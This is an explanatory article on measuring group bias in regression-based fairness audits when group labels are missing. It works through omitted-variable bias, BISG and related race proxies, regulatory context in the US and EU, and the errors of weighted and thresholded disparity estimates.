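# Detecting group bias in regression audits when group membership is not recorded

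## What goes wrong in a regression audit when the group label is missing

In a fairness audit, an investigator checks whether an organisation's decisions, such as salaries, loan approvals or insurance premiums, leave members of one group worse off than comparable people in another. The groups are usually those that anti-discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. In a regression audit, the investigator does this by fitting an equation that predicts the outcome from the recorded facts that ought to matter (for pay, these might be experience and qualifications) and a variable for group membership. The coefficient on that variable shows how far apart the two groups' outcomes are when everything else in the equation is equal.

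All this requires a column in the data for group membership, which many lenders, insurers and employers don't have, in some cases because the law forbids them to ask. Auditors then try to infer membership, or at least the size of the gap, in one of four ways. They use proxies such as surnames and addresses, look for clusters in the other recorded features, check whether outcomes seem to follow two equations instead of one, or use a procedure that fits a regression and sorts people into groups at the same time. How well any of these can work depends on how the missing column affects the regression, which a small model with a known answer illustrates.

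### The model and its terms

Barik and Honorio (2021), in *Fair Sparse Regression with Clustering*, write one person's outcome as

y = xᵀw + γz + e

The outcome is y, and x is the list of recorded features. Multiplying each feature by its weight in w and adding the results gives xᵀw. The unrecorded group label z is +1 for members of the favoured group and −1 for members of the other. Membership raises or lowers the outcome by the bias size γ, a positive number, so two people with identical features but different labels differ by 2γ on average. This difference is the group gap. The term e covers everything else that affects the outcome. It averages zero, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. In Barik and Honorio's illustration, y is a job candidate's market salary, x is the candidate's skills, and z is the candidate's population group, which is not public knowledge.

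A residual is the outcome minus what the regression predicts from the recorded features. If someone earns 80 and the regression predicts 74, their residual is 6.

The group gap differs from the demographic disparity, a cruder measure that does not adjust for features. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) defines the demographic disparity as the average outcome in the advantaged group minus the average outcome in the disadvantaged group. Either the group gap or the disparity can be zero while the other is large.

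Even with perfect labels, γ measures discrimination only to the extent that x contains the right features. If a professional licence raises pay and is more common in one group, but is missing from the file, its effect will appear in γ. The opposite error is to include a feature that is itself a product of past discrimination. If the firm used to turn away applicants from one group, members of that group have less experience today, and an audit that compares people with equal experience misses that part of the harm.

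### A salary example

Take a firm with two groups of equal size, and measure pay in thousands:

pay = 50 + 2x + 3z + e

The single feature x is years of experience, the bias size is 3 and the noise level is 6. We set x = 10 + z + u, where u is individual variation with a standard deviation of 2, so the favoured group averages 11 years of experience and the other group averages 9.

Average pay is 50 + 2·11 + 3 = 75 in the favoured group and 50 + 2·9 − 3 = 65 in the other, so the demographic disparity is 10. The favoured group's two extra years of experience, at 2 a year, account for 4 of it. The remaining 6 is the gap at equal experience, 2γ. An auditor who has the labels and regresses pay on both x and z will find this gap, apart from sampling error.

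Without z, the auditor can only regress pay on experience, x. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of experience and pay divided by the variance of experience. The variance of experience is 5, of which 1 comes from z (a variable that is +1 or −1 equally often has variance 1) and 4 comes from u. The effect of experience on pay contributes 2·5 = 10 to the covariance, and the label contributes 3·1 = 3 because people with more experience are more often members of the favoured group. The slope is therefore 13/5 = 2.6, while the true value of a year of experience is 2. The line passes through the overall averages, 10 years and pay of 70, so its intercept is 70 − 2.6·10 = 44.

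The extra 0.6 is omitted-variable bias, the error in a coefficient when a variable left out of the regression both affects the outcome and correlates with an included variable. Here it equals γ times the covariance of x and z, divided by the variance of x.

Suppose somebody later finds the labels and hands them to the auditor, who averages the residuals of each group without fitting the line again.

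| | Favoured group (z = +1) | Other group (z = −1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Average pay | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Pay predicted by 44 + 2.6x | 72.6 | 67.4 | 5.2 |
| Average residual | 2.4 | −2.4 | 4.8 |

The residuals differ by 4.8 between the groups, although the true gap is 6. The other 1.2 is counted as an effect of experience, because the fitted slope is off by 0.6 and the groups are two years apart in experience. Once labels are available, refitting the regression with z included corrects the error. Comparing residuals from the old fit understates the gap, however many employees there are.

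Omitted-variable bias arises only if group membership both affects the outcome and is correlated with a feature in the regression. If the two groups in the firm above had the same experience, the slope would stay at 2 and losing the label would only add scatter, raising the standard deviation of the residuals from 6 to √(36 + 9), about 6.7. Barik and Honorio's model is of this milder kind, because they centre the features at zero and give the two groups expected outcomes of +γ and −γ, which holds only if the features contribute equally to both groups on average. They still warn that a plain lasso (least-squares regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero) estimates w inaccurately when z is left out. They propose subtracting γ from the favoured group's outcomes and adding it to the other's, which makes the group averages equal in their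 model. In the firm, the same correction would leave averages of 72 and 68, because it does not remove the effect of the difference in experience.

Without further assumptions, an auditor who lacks labels cannot detect the gap of 6, however much data they collect. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. In this example, γ is identifiable when z is recorded. Without z, the data are pairs of experience and pay, and any set of such pairs can be described without groups, as average pay at each level of experience plus noise. Only an assumption can rule out that description, for instance that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width at every level of experience. Even an assumption that makes γ identifiable may help little with a sample of ordinary size. At ten years of experience,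 where the two groups are equally common, pay is a blend of two bell curves whose centres are 6 apart, each with a standard deviation of 6. This blend has a single hump, because two humps appear only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the bias

The table's row of predicted pay shows what people would earn if the firm removed group membership from its records and set all future salaries by the formula it fitted to past ones, 44 + 2.6x. Many organisations would think this policy fair, and any two people with equal experience would earn the same. Yet the groups' average pay would differ by 5.2, compared with 4 if the firm valued experience at its true rate of 2 a year. The extra 1.2 is the old bias, which the formula preserves by over-rewarding experience, and it is the same 1.2 that is missing from the residuals.

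In general, if the recorded features predict a share R² of the variation in z (1/5 in the firm), a formula fitted without z reproduces 2γR² of the group gap through those features and leaves 2γ(1 − R²) in the residuals. Suppose the file also included postcode, school and gaps in employment, and the recorded features together predicted 90 per cent of the variation in group membership. The formula would then reproduce 5.4 of the original gap of 6, and the average residuals of the two groups would differ by only 0.6. Adding features that help predict group membership therefore leaves more of the bias in the predictions and makes it harder to see in the residuals.

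Barik and Honorio use "red-lining effect", a term from earlier work by Toon Calders, for indirect discrimination through attributes that correlate with a sensitive attribute after it has been identified and removed. The term recalls the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. They add that their model avoids the effect because it looks directly for people whose outcomes are too high or too low, rather than for the sensitive attribute. That seems right only for bias that the features do not predict. If an employer pays less to everybody from certain postcodes, and postcode is one of the features in x, the penalty becomes part of xᵀw, leaving no cluster of unusually low residuals to find.

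A gap can also arise without a biased history. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that approves every applicant with a high income and rejects every applicant with a low one, whatever their race. In the advantaged group, 70 of 100 applicants have high incomes, compared with 30 of 100 in the disadvantaged group. The demographic disparity is therefore 40 percentage points, although there is no gap between applicants with equal incomes. Regression cannot settle whether the lender has done anything wrong, which is a question for law and ethics.

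The phrase "fairness under unawareness" has two meanings in this literature. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, reserve it for the idea that a system is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. The firm's new pay formula meets that condition and is a counterexample to the idea. Chen and colleagues, who use the phrase as their paper's title, mean the situation of an auditor who must assess a system without the labels.

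### What an audit may set out to show

People who commission an audit without group labels can want different things from it, and evidence that meets one need can be useless for another.

The most modest aim is to show that some hidden group exists, meaning that the outcomes or features fall into two populations that one equation does not describe. Given assumptions about the noise, the data alone can provide evidence of this, but it cannot show what the groups are. Two clusters of salaries might be men and women, or the day shift and the night shift. Barik and Honorio acknowledge that finding the positively and negatively biased groups may not be the same as finding the sensitive attribute.

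To measure the gap for a specific group, for example women or Black applicants, an auditor needs something that links the data to that group, such as a proxy or a sample of people whose membership is known. The auditor does not need a correct label for each person. An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are wrong, if the auditor knows how often they are wrong and the errors are unrelated to the outcome. These conditions fail often enough in practice that much of the literature on proxies deals with the problem.

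Labelling individuals is the hardest of these tasks, and a firm that wants to compensate the people it underpaid has to attempt it. Accuracy depends on the size of the bias relative to the noise. In the salary example, if the auditor knows the true weights, the noise follows a bell curve, and everybody who earns more than 50 + 2x is labelled "favoured", the labels are right for 69 per cent of employees, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Hiring a million more people would make the estimates of the weights and the gap more precise but would not improve that figure, because each new employee's label is also unknown. Methods that guarantee the correct label for every person in the sample therefore need much less noisy data.

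### Why the labels are missing

People sometimes decline to state their group when an organisation asks. Wang and colleagues mention health survey respondents who leave gender blank because they want privacy or think it irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex because they expect discrimination. They also report that only 14 per cent of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta's platforms. These blanks are unlikely to be random. If the people with most to fear are the most likely to decline, a gap computed from those who answered can be too small. Administrative practice also leaves labels missing. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that American health plans could ask new members for their race and ethnicity but could not obtain this information for existing members.

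In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for bias detection, but only for providers (developers) of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception because, according to its Recital 9, bias can also come from the organisations that deploy such systems and from systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The recital treats bias detection as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits the use of sensitive data. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a briefing from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

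The exception is narrow. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers process such data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among the conditions listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, are that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, that technical limits restrict re-use, and that the holder deletes the data after correcting the bias. The same amending regulation postpones the rules for high-risk systems, so for a while companies may look for bias before they are required to. A company that never asked for ethnicity still has to collect it, and its customers may refuse to give it. Article 4a also does not cover an employer who audits salaries that managers set by hand, with no AI system involved.

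In the United States, whether lending data include group labels depends largely on the type of loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions. One exception lets a lender collect this information in a self-test of its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they need not answer. The large exception is home loans, for which lenders must ask, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally requires them to report race, ethnicity and sex. Lenders usually have no such record for car loans or credit cards.

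Mortgage data include a recorded group label, so they can support an ordinary audit. A New York attorney general's report, cited in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), found that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Researchers also use mortgage files to test methods meant for data without group labels, because they can compare the inferred label with the recorded one. It is less certain how far the results carry over to car loans.

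Small-business loans fall in between. Congress required lenders to collect data on them in 2010, but the CFPB narrowed the requirement in May 2026. Its new rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, removes small loans, agricultural loans and merchant cash advances from coverage, and drops the data on prices and reasons for denial. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply. These deletions make regression audits harder because the data will include who owned the business but not what the loan cost.

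### What American regulators still ask of an audit

The bar on asking about race remains in place after a year in which the federal government gave up much of the enforcement that made the bar's consequences so contentious. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a policy burdens a protected group more heavily without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to abandon the theory as far as they could. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's summary of the changes mentions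 no change to the bar on asking.

The revised rule has applied since 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Briefing is scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts, as Rouzer reports for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in that suit.

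The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August 2026, announcing that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, a law firm's note, groups the move with similar ones by the CFPB and the federal housing and justice departments. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticizes the inference of race from names and addresses as one of the "dodgy statistical methodologies" that such claims encourage. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA, and it reserves the right to ask in those cases whether a neutral-looking policy masks an intention to discriminate. A raw demographic disparity is weak evidence of intent, but a gap that persists among people with the same features bears on intent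 more directly. Regression audits are therefore still of some use in federal cases, though an auditor of car loans still has no group labels to run one with.

The FTC's statement expressly does not override state law. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. In insurance, where companies increasingly price with outside consumer data and predictive models, some state regulators have been moving towards inferred labels. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point to New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 and to Colorado's testing framework under the statute SB21-169, which was still a draft when they wrote. Both anticipate that an insurer without recorded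 race may infer it by accepted statistical methods and then use the inferred labels to test its decisions for disparities.

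## Inferring group membership from names and addresses

A lender that may not ask about race still has its customers' names and addresses. Many American surnames are much more common in one racial group than in the others, and many neighbourhoods are home mainly to one group. A recorded variable that helps predict group membership is called a proxy, and a person's estimated probability of belonging to a group, given the proxies, is called the proxy probability. The standard way to compute it is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott of the RAND Corporation and colleagues introduced in 2009 for research on health care. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the bureau used BISG to examine car loans and other credit for which lenders had no record of race.

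### Deriving BISG from Bayes' rule

Call a person's race r, their surname s and the area where they live g. The calculation starts from P(r | s), the share of people with that surname who belong to each race. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of learning the address:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(g | r, s)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for every race and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is the share of people of race r and surname s who live in area g. The census publishes no table of this, but it does publish race by area, which gives P(g | r), the share of all people of race r who live in area g. BISG uses that instead:

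P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(g | r)

This is exact if surname and address are independent given race. For example, Black Americans named Johnson would have to be spread over the country in the same way as Black Americans with other surnames.

The calculation is easier to do by hand with P(g | r) replaced by the race's share of the area's population divided by its share of the country's. The two differ only by a factor that is the same for every race, so it cancels. Here is the calculation for somebody called Johnson in a county where 40 per cent of residents are Black.

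| | Black | White | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Johnson | 34.4% | 54.4% | 11.2% |
| Share of the county | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the country | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| County share ÷ country share | 3.33 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Surname share × this ratio | 1.147 | 0.272 | 0.120 |
| Proxy probability | 74.5% | 17.7% | 7.8% |

Most Johnsons nationally are White, but Black people are 3.3 times as common in this county as in the country, and White people are half as common, so a Johnson who lives in the county is most likely Black. The surname shares come from *Testing racial predictions with BISG*, and the other shares are round numbers. Using real figures for Essex County, New Jersey, the same paper calculates a 73.9 per cent probability that a Johnson there is Black.

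In practice, much of the work is matching records. The CFPB took its surname shares from a census list of the 151,671 surnames that at least 100 people held in 2000. For addresses, it used the racial make-up of adults in the census block group, a small cluster of blocks, or in the ZIP code if its software could not locate the exact building. The surname list covers about 90 per cent of the population. The CFPB dropped everybody else from its analysis, whereas Elliott and colleagues had kept them and estimated the racial make-up of the unlisted population as a whole. People with unlisted surnames are not a random sample of the country. The list omits many minority surnames because fewer people hold them, as Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*.

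### When surname and address are not independent

People tend to live near relatives and others of similar background, which contradicts the independence assumption. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese.

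To measure the error caused by the independence assumption, they used voter registers from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. They computed every input to BISG from a register and then applied BISG to the same voters. Because the inputs were exact, any error in the predicted number of voters of each race had to come from the assumption. For Florida as a whole in 2020, the errors were small: BISG undercounted Black voters by 2.1 per cent and overcounted Hispanic voters by 1.9 per cent. The errors were much larger at the county level. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88 per cent of Florida's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90 per cent of counties. This is a problem for audits because a lender's customers usually resemble a few counties more than a whole state.

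### Adding first names

Black and White Americans often have similar surnames but distinctive first names, as *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) notes. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Ioan Voicu proposed in 2018, therefore adds a factor for the first name f:

P(r | s, f, g) ∝ P(r | s) · P(f | r) · P(g | r)

If the Johnson in the table has a first name three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the probability that this person is Black rises from 74.5 to 90 per cent.

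BIFSG assumes that first name, surname and address are independent within each race, which is also doubtful. An Asian American with a Vietnamese surname is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a Vietnamese first name. Treating the two names as independent therefore counts some of the same evidence twice and makes the probability too extreme. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, the original first-name data covered only 91,526 names, drawn from about 2.7 million mortgage records.

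### Who gets the wrong label

According to Auto Finance News, Elliott has said that BISG was meant for comparing large groups and that guessing whether a particular person is Black or White is "inherently harder". Tests on people whose race is recorded confirm this and also show that the errors are unevenly distributed.

*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) tested several methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, the American government's pandemic lending scheme for small businesses. It gave each borrower the most probable race according to each method and compared these labels with the borrowers' own reports. Every method labelled too many owners White and too few Black. Of the borrowers, 56 per cent reported being White and 24 per cent Black. The worst method, a machine-learning classifier called NamePrism designed to recognise nationalities worldwide,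 put these shares at 83 and 3 per cent. BISG and BIFSG were much closer but erred in the same direction. A likely reason is that any method relying on surnames and addresses will label a Black owner as White if they have a surname like Smith and an address in a mostly White area.

BIFSG had the best overall scores for labelling individuals, though surnames alone did better for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez then used the labels to estimate racial gaps in how often borrowers got their loans from online "fintech" lenders. BIFSG overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40 per cent and got the direction of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers wrong. How accurately a method labels people is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it measures a gap, because the estimated gap also depends on how the labelling errors relate to the outcome.

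An auditor also cannot safely apply a correction learned in one place to another. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) compared methods on voter registers from four states. BISG, with first and middle names added, underestimated the Black share of neighbourhoods in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina but overestimated it in California. An upward adjustment based on the three southern states would therefore have made the error in California worse. Machine-learning models trained on three states and tested on the fourth classified individuals better than BISG did, but their results for the make-up of neighbourhoods were mixed.

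Greengard and Gelman cite Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber's *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* as evidence that BISG's errors are also correlated with socioeconomic and demographic factors. This is a serious defect for a lending audit, because these factors, including income, also affect who gets a loan.

### Correcting the probabilities

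Proxy probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. Calibration matters more than labelling each person correctly when an auditor only wants averages.

BISG probabilities can be wrong for a lender's applicants even when the census tables are accurate, because BISG describes the residents of an area rather than the people who applied. Suppose BISG gives an applicant named Johnson a 74.5 per cent probability of being Black. If Black residents of Johnson's county are half as likely as other residents to apply, the correct probability is 59 per cent. When the CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants, the summed probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4 per cent, according to RATA Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

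Greengard and Gelman's remedy is raking, an old technique for making a table agree with known totals. They start with the BISG estimate of the number of voters for every combination of surname, county and race, then scale these estimates until they match the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter register, and the number of voters of each race in the state, from a government survey. Because the surname counts are specific to each county, the result no longer depends on the independence assumption. In 2020 data, raking reduced the average error in county estimates from 10 to 4 per cent in Florida and from 7 to 3 per cent in North Carolina. Raking is harder to apply to a lender's files because a lender knows how many of its customers in each county have each surname but seldom has a trustworthy total by race.

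Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead use a sample of people whose race and outcome are both known. Their contextual BISG estimates the racial make-up of each area separately for each outcome, such as approval and rejection. Most areas have few people in the sample, so the method adds the sample's counts to scaled-down census counts. Suppose an area has 500 White and 500 Black adults in the census, and the scaling factor is 0.02. If the sample contains 4 White and 16 Black rejected applicants from that area, the combined counts are 14 and 26. The estimated Black share of rejected applicants is then 65 per cent, between the census figure of 50 and the sample figure of 80.

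### Replacing the surname table with lists of names

BISG needs a table of surnames by race. Few countries have one, and the American table covers only broad categories, so it cannot distinguish Korean from Chinese Americans. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with a list of typical names for each group, which a researcher can compile from records or have a large language model write.

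List-based BISG uses its lists only to sort names into clusters, because being on a list is not good evidence of group membership by itself. For example, "Lee" appears on a model-written list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. To form the clusters, software converts each name into an embedding, a set of numbers that is similar for similar names. A statistical model learns to predict from the embedding whether a name is on each group's list. Names with similar predictions go into the same cluster, including names that are on no list.

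What remains is to find how common each cluster is within each group, and geography supplies the answer. Take two towns. Group A makes up 80 per cent of the first town and group B 20 per cent, while in the second A makes up 30 per cent and B 70 per cent. Names from a certain cluster belong to 20 per cent of people in the first town and 45 per cent in the second. If p is the share of A with such names and q the share of B, then

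0.8p + 0.2q = 0.20

0.3p + 0.7q = 0.45

and the solution is p = 0.1 and q = 0.6. Bayes' rule then works as before. Somebody in the first town with a name from this cluster has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 per cent of belonging to B, compared with 20 per cent for residents in general. With hundreds of areas, a regression takes the place of the two equations.

The calculation works only if the mix of groups differs between areas and the share of each group's members whose names fall in the cluster is the same everywhere. The second condition is weaker than BISG's assumption. Hispanic residents may have mostly Mexican surnames in one county and mostly Cuban surnames in another, which violates BISG's assumption but not this condition, as long as both kinds of surname fall into the same cluster. Poor lists make the clusters less informative but don't make the probabilities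 wrong, as long as the auditor knows each area's mix of groups. If the auditor doesn't know it, the method needs lists so distinctive that no member of one group has a name on another group's list.

Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, using lists of 1,000 surnames per group from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. It identified White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida nearly as well as BISG did, but it was worse for Black and Asian voters. Only 17 per cent of Florida voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. In Lebanon, which has had no census since 1932, the researchers used the method to infer the religious sect of 3.7 million voters and then estimated what share of each sect's members were young adults. The typical error in a district was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when using location alone.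 However, among voters with a probability near 98 per cent of being Armenian Orthodox, only 75 per cent were, because Armenian Catholics and Protestants have Armenian surnames too.

### From probabilities to a disparity

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial, based partly on BISG. Critics then found that BISG tended to overestimate disparities, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why. They write A for the group, which is either a (advantaged) or b (disadvantaged). Y is the outcome, which is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a rejected one. Z stands for the proxies and is unrelated to the label z in the salary model.

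A thresholded estimate uses a cut-off q of at least one half. People whose probability of belonging to group a exceeds q are labelled a, those whose probability of belonging to group b exceeds q are labelled b, and the analysis leaves out the rest. The estimated disparity is the approval rate of those labelled a minus the approval rate of those labelled b.

A weighted estimate has no cut-off. It counts each applicant in both groups, in proportion to the proxy probabilities, so somebody with a 70 per cent probability of belonging to a counts as 0.7 of a person in a and 0.3 in b. The estimated approval rate of group u, which can be a or b, is

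Σ P(A=u | Z) · Y / Σ P(A=u | Z)

where both sums run over all applicants.

The choice between assigning each person the most probable group and using the probabilities directly matters even for a simple count. Chasalow and colleagues overestimated the White share of Florida's electorate by 5.8 percentage points when they gave each voter the most probable race according to BISG, and underestimated it by 1.4 points when they added up the probabilities instead.

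Both are estimates of the demographic disparity. To adjust for income or credit history, auditors usually add the inferred label or the probability to a regression, which creates further problems.

### A lender with two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender that serves a rich area and a poor one, each with 100 applicants. Group a makes up 70 per cent of the rich area and 30 per cent of the poor one. Within each area the lender slightly favours group b.

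| | Group a approved | Group b approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 |
| Poor area | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 |
| Both areas | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true disparity is 55 − 45 = 10 percentage points. Now suppose the auditor knows only which area each applicant lives in and each group's share of that area.

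A cut-off of one half labels everybody in the rich area a and everybody in the poor area b. The thresholded estimate is therefore the difference between the two areas, 73 − 27 = 46 points.

For the weighted estimate, each applicant in the rich area counts as 0.7 of a member of group a, and each applicant in the poor area as 0.3. Group a's estimated approval rate is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 per cent, and group b's is 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8 per cent. The estimated disparity is 18.4 points, which is much closer to 10 but still nearly double it. More applicants would not reduce the error, because the example has no sampling error and the proxy probabilities are exactly right.

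### Why the weighted estimate errs

Chen and colleagues prove that, as the number of applicants grows, the weighted estimate of group u's approval rate differs from the true rate by

−E[Cov(1{A=u}, Y | Z)] / P(A=u)

The term 1{A=u} equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everybody else. Among people with the same proxies, its covariance with Y is positive if members of u have a higher average Y than non-members. E averages this covariance over all values of the proxies, and P(A=u) is the group's share of all applicants. The error arises because the weighted estimate treats all people with the same proxies alike, so it attributes part of each group's outcomes to the other group.

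In the rich area, the covariance for group a is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.021. In the poor area, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.30), which is also −0.021. Dividing by one half, the share of applicants in group a, and reversing the sign gives 0.042. The estimate for group a is therefore 4.2 points too high. The estimate for group b is 4.2 points too low, and the two errors together account for the excess of 8.4 points.

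The direction of the error depends on which group the lender favours among applicants from the same neighbourhood. If group a had the 80 and 30 per cent approval rates and group b had the 70 and 20 per cent rates, the true disparity would be 30 points and the weighted estimate would be 21.6. An auditor who suspects discrimination against b should therefore expect the weighted estimate to be too small.

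The error disappears if the proxies include everything that the lender used to decide. People with the same proxies then all get the same decision, so Y does not vary among them and the covariance is zero. The lender described earlier, which approves everybody with a high income and nobody with a low one, meets this condition if each neighbourhood has a single income level. The weighted estimate is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 points, which is correct, while the thresholded estimate is 100. Chen and colleagues confirmed the result by simulating decisions for real mortgage applicants based only on income decile. When they used the same deciles as the proxy for race, the weighted estimate matched the true disparity.

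The condition is most plausible for a scoring algorithm whose inputs the auditor can see. Even then, the auditor needs the probability of belonging to each group given all those inputs, and the census has no table of race by surname, address, income and credit score. The condition is much less plausible for a loan officer who meets the applicants. If the officer treats people differently because of their race, outcomes will differ between people of different races with identical proxies, so an auditor who relies on the condition assumes that this form of discrimination is absent.

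### Why the thresholded estimate errs

A threshold causes two kinds of mistake: it puts some people into u who do not belong there, and it fails to put some members of u into u. Chen and colleagues express the resulting error as a sum of three terms, which simplifies to

Δ₁ · P(A≠u | labelled u) − Δ₂ · P(not labelled u | A=u)

Here Δ₁ is the difference in outcomes between people wrongly labelled u and people rightly labelled u. Δ₂ is the outcome of true members of u whom the threshold misses minus the outcome of those it catches. If the proxy is the neighbourhood, Δ₁ compares members of different groups who live in the same kind of area, so it is roughly a within-neighbourhood difference. Δ₂ compares members of the same group who live in different areas, so it is roughly a between-neighbourhood difference.

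For group a in the example, Δ₁ is 80 − 70 = 10 points and Δ₂ is 20 − 70 = −50 points. Three in ten people labelled a belong to b, and the threshold leaves out three in ten members of a. The error is 10 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.3 = 18 points, which raises the estimated rate from the true 55 per cent to 73. For group b the error is −18 points, so the estimated gap between a and b is 36 points too high. Of those 36 points, 30 come from the difference between the areas and 6 from the lender's preference for b within them. If the lender favoured a instead, the 6 points would change sign, and the estimated gap would still be 24 points too high.

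Labels based on surnames can produce the opposite error. Chasalow and colleagues consider people in a single area whom an auditor labels by their most probable race, and they assume that surnames are unrelated to outcomes once race and area are fixed. Labelling people this way makes the estimated disparity too small. If 20 per cent of those labelled b really belong to group a, and 15 per cent of those labelled a belong to group b, the estimate is 35 per cent too small. BISG combines surnames with addresses, so both effects are present, and whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how much outcomes differ between neighbourhoods.

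### The test on mortgage data

To see which errors prevail in practice, Chen and colleagues used public records of American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, about 17 million of them with race, location and decision recorded. The public file omits names, so their only proxy was the racial make-up of adults in the applicant's census tract, an area somewhat larger than a block group. In one Alabama tract, for example, 86 per cent of adults were White and 10 per cent were Black, so they assigned every applicant from that tract a 0.86 probability of being White and a 0.10 probability of being Black. They compared the disparities in the recorded data with the weighted estimate and with thresholded estimates using cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

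The thresholded estimates of approval rates were accurate for White applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so they overstated both groups' disparities with White applicants. The Black applicants whom a threshold identifies live in mostly Black tracts, and they are approved less often than Black applicants elsewhere. The weighted estimate understated both disparities, because most people live in tracts where lenders approve White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are less segregated, the weighted estimate of the disparity was only slightly too low, and the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the cut-off.

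Raising the cut-off made the overstatement worse. A stricter cut-off keeps only the people whose group is fairly certain, and those people live in the most segregated places and are unlike the rest of their group. It also discards a great deal of data, as the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63 per cent at 0.9.

Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is best. It did better here because the within-neighbourhood and between-neighbourhood errors happened to offset more evenly, and an auditor without the true labels cannot tell whether that will happen elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also expect BISG to overstate disparities, largely because it too uses addresses, but they did not test this directly.

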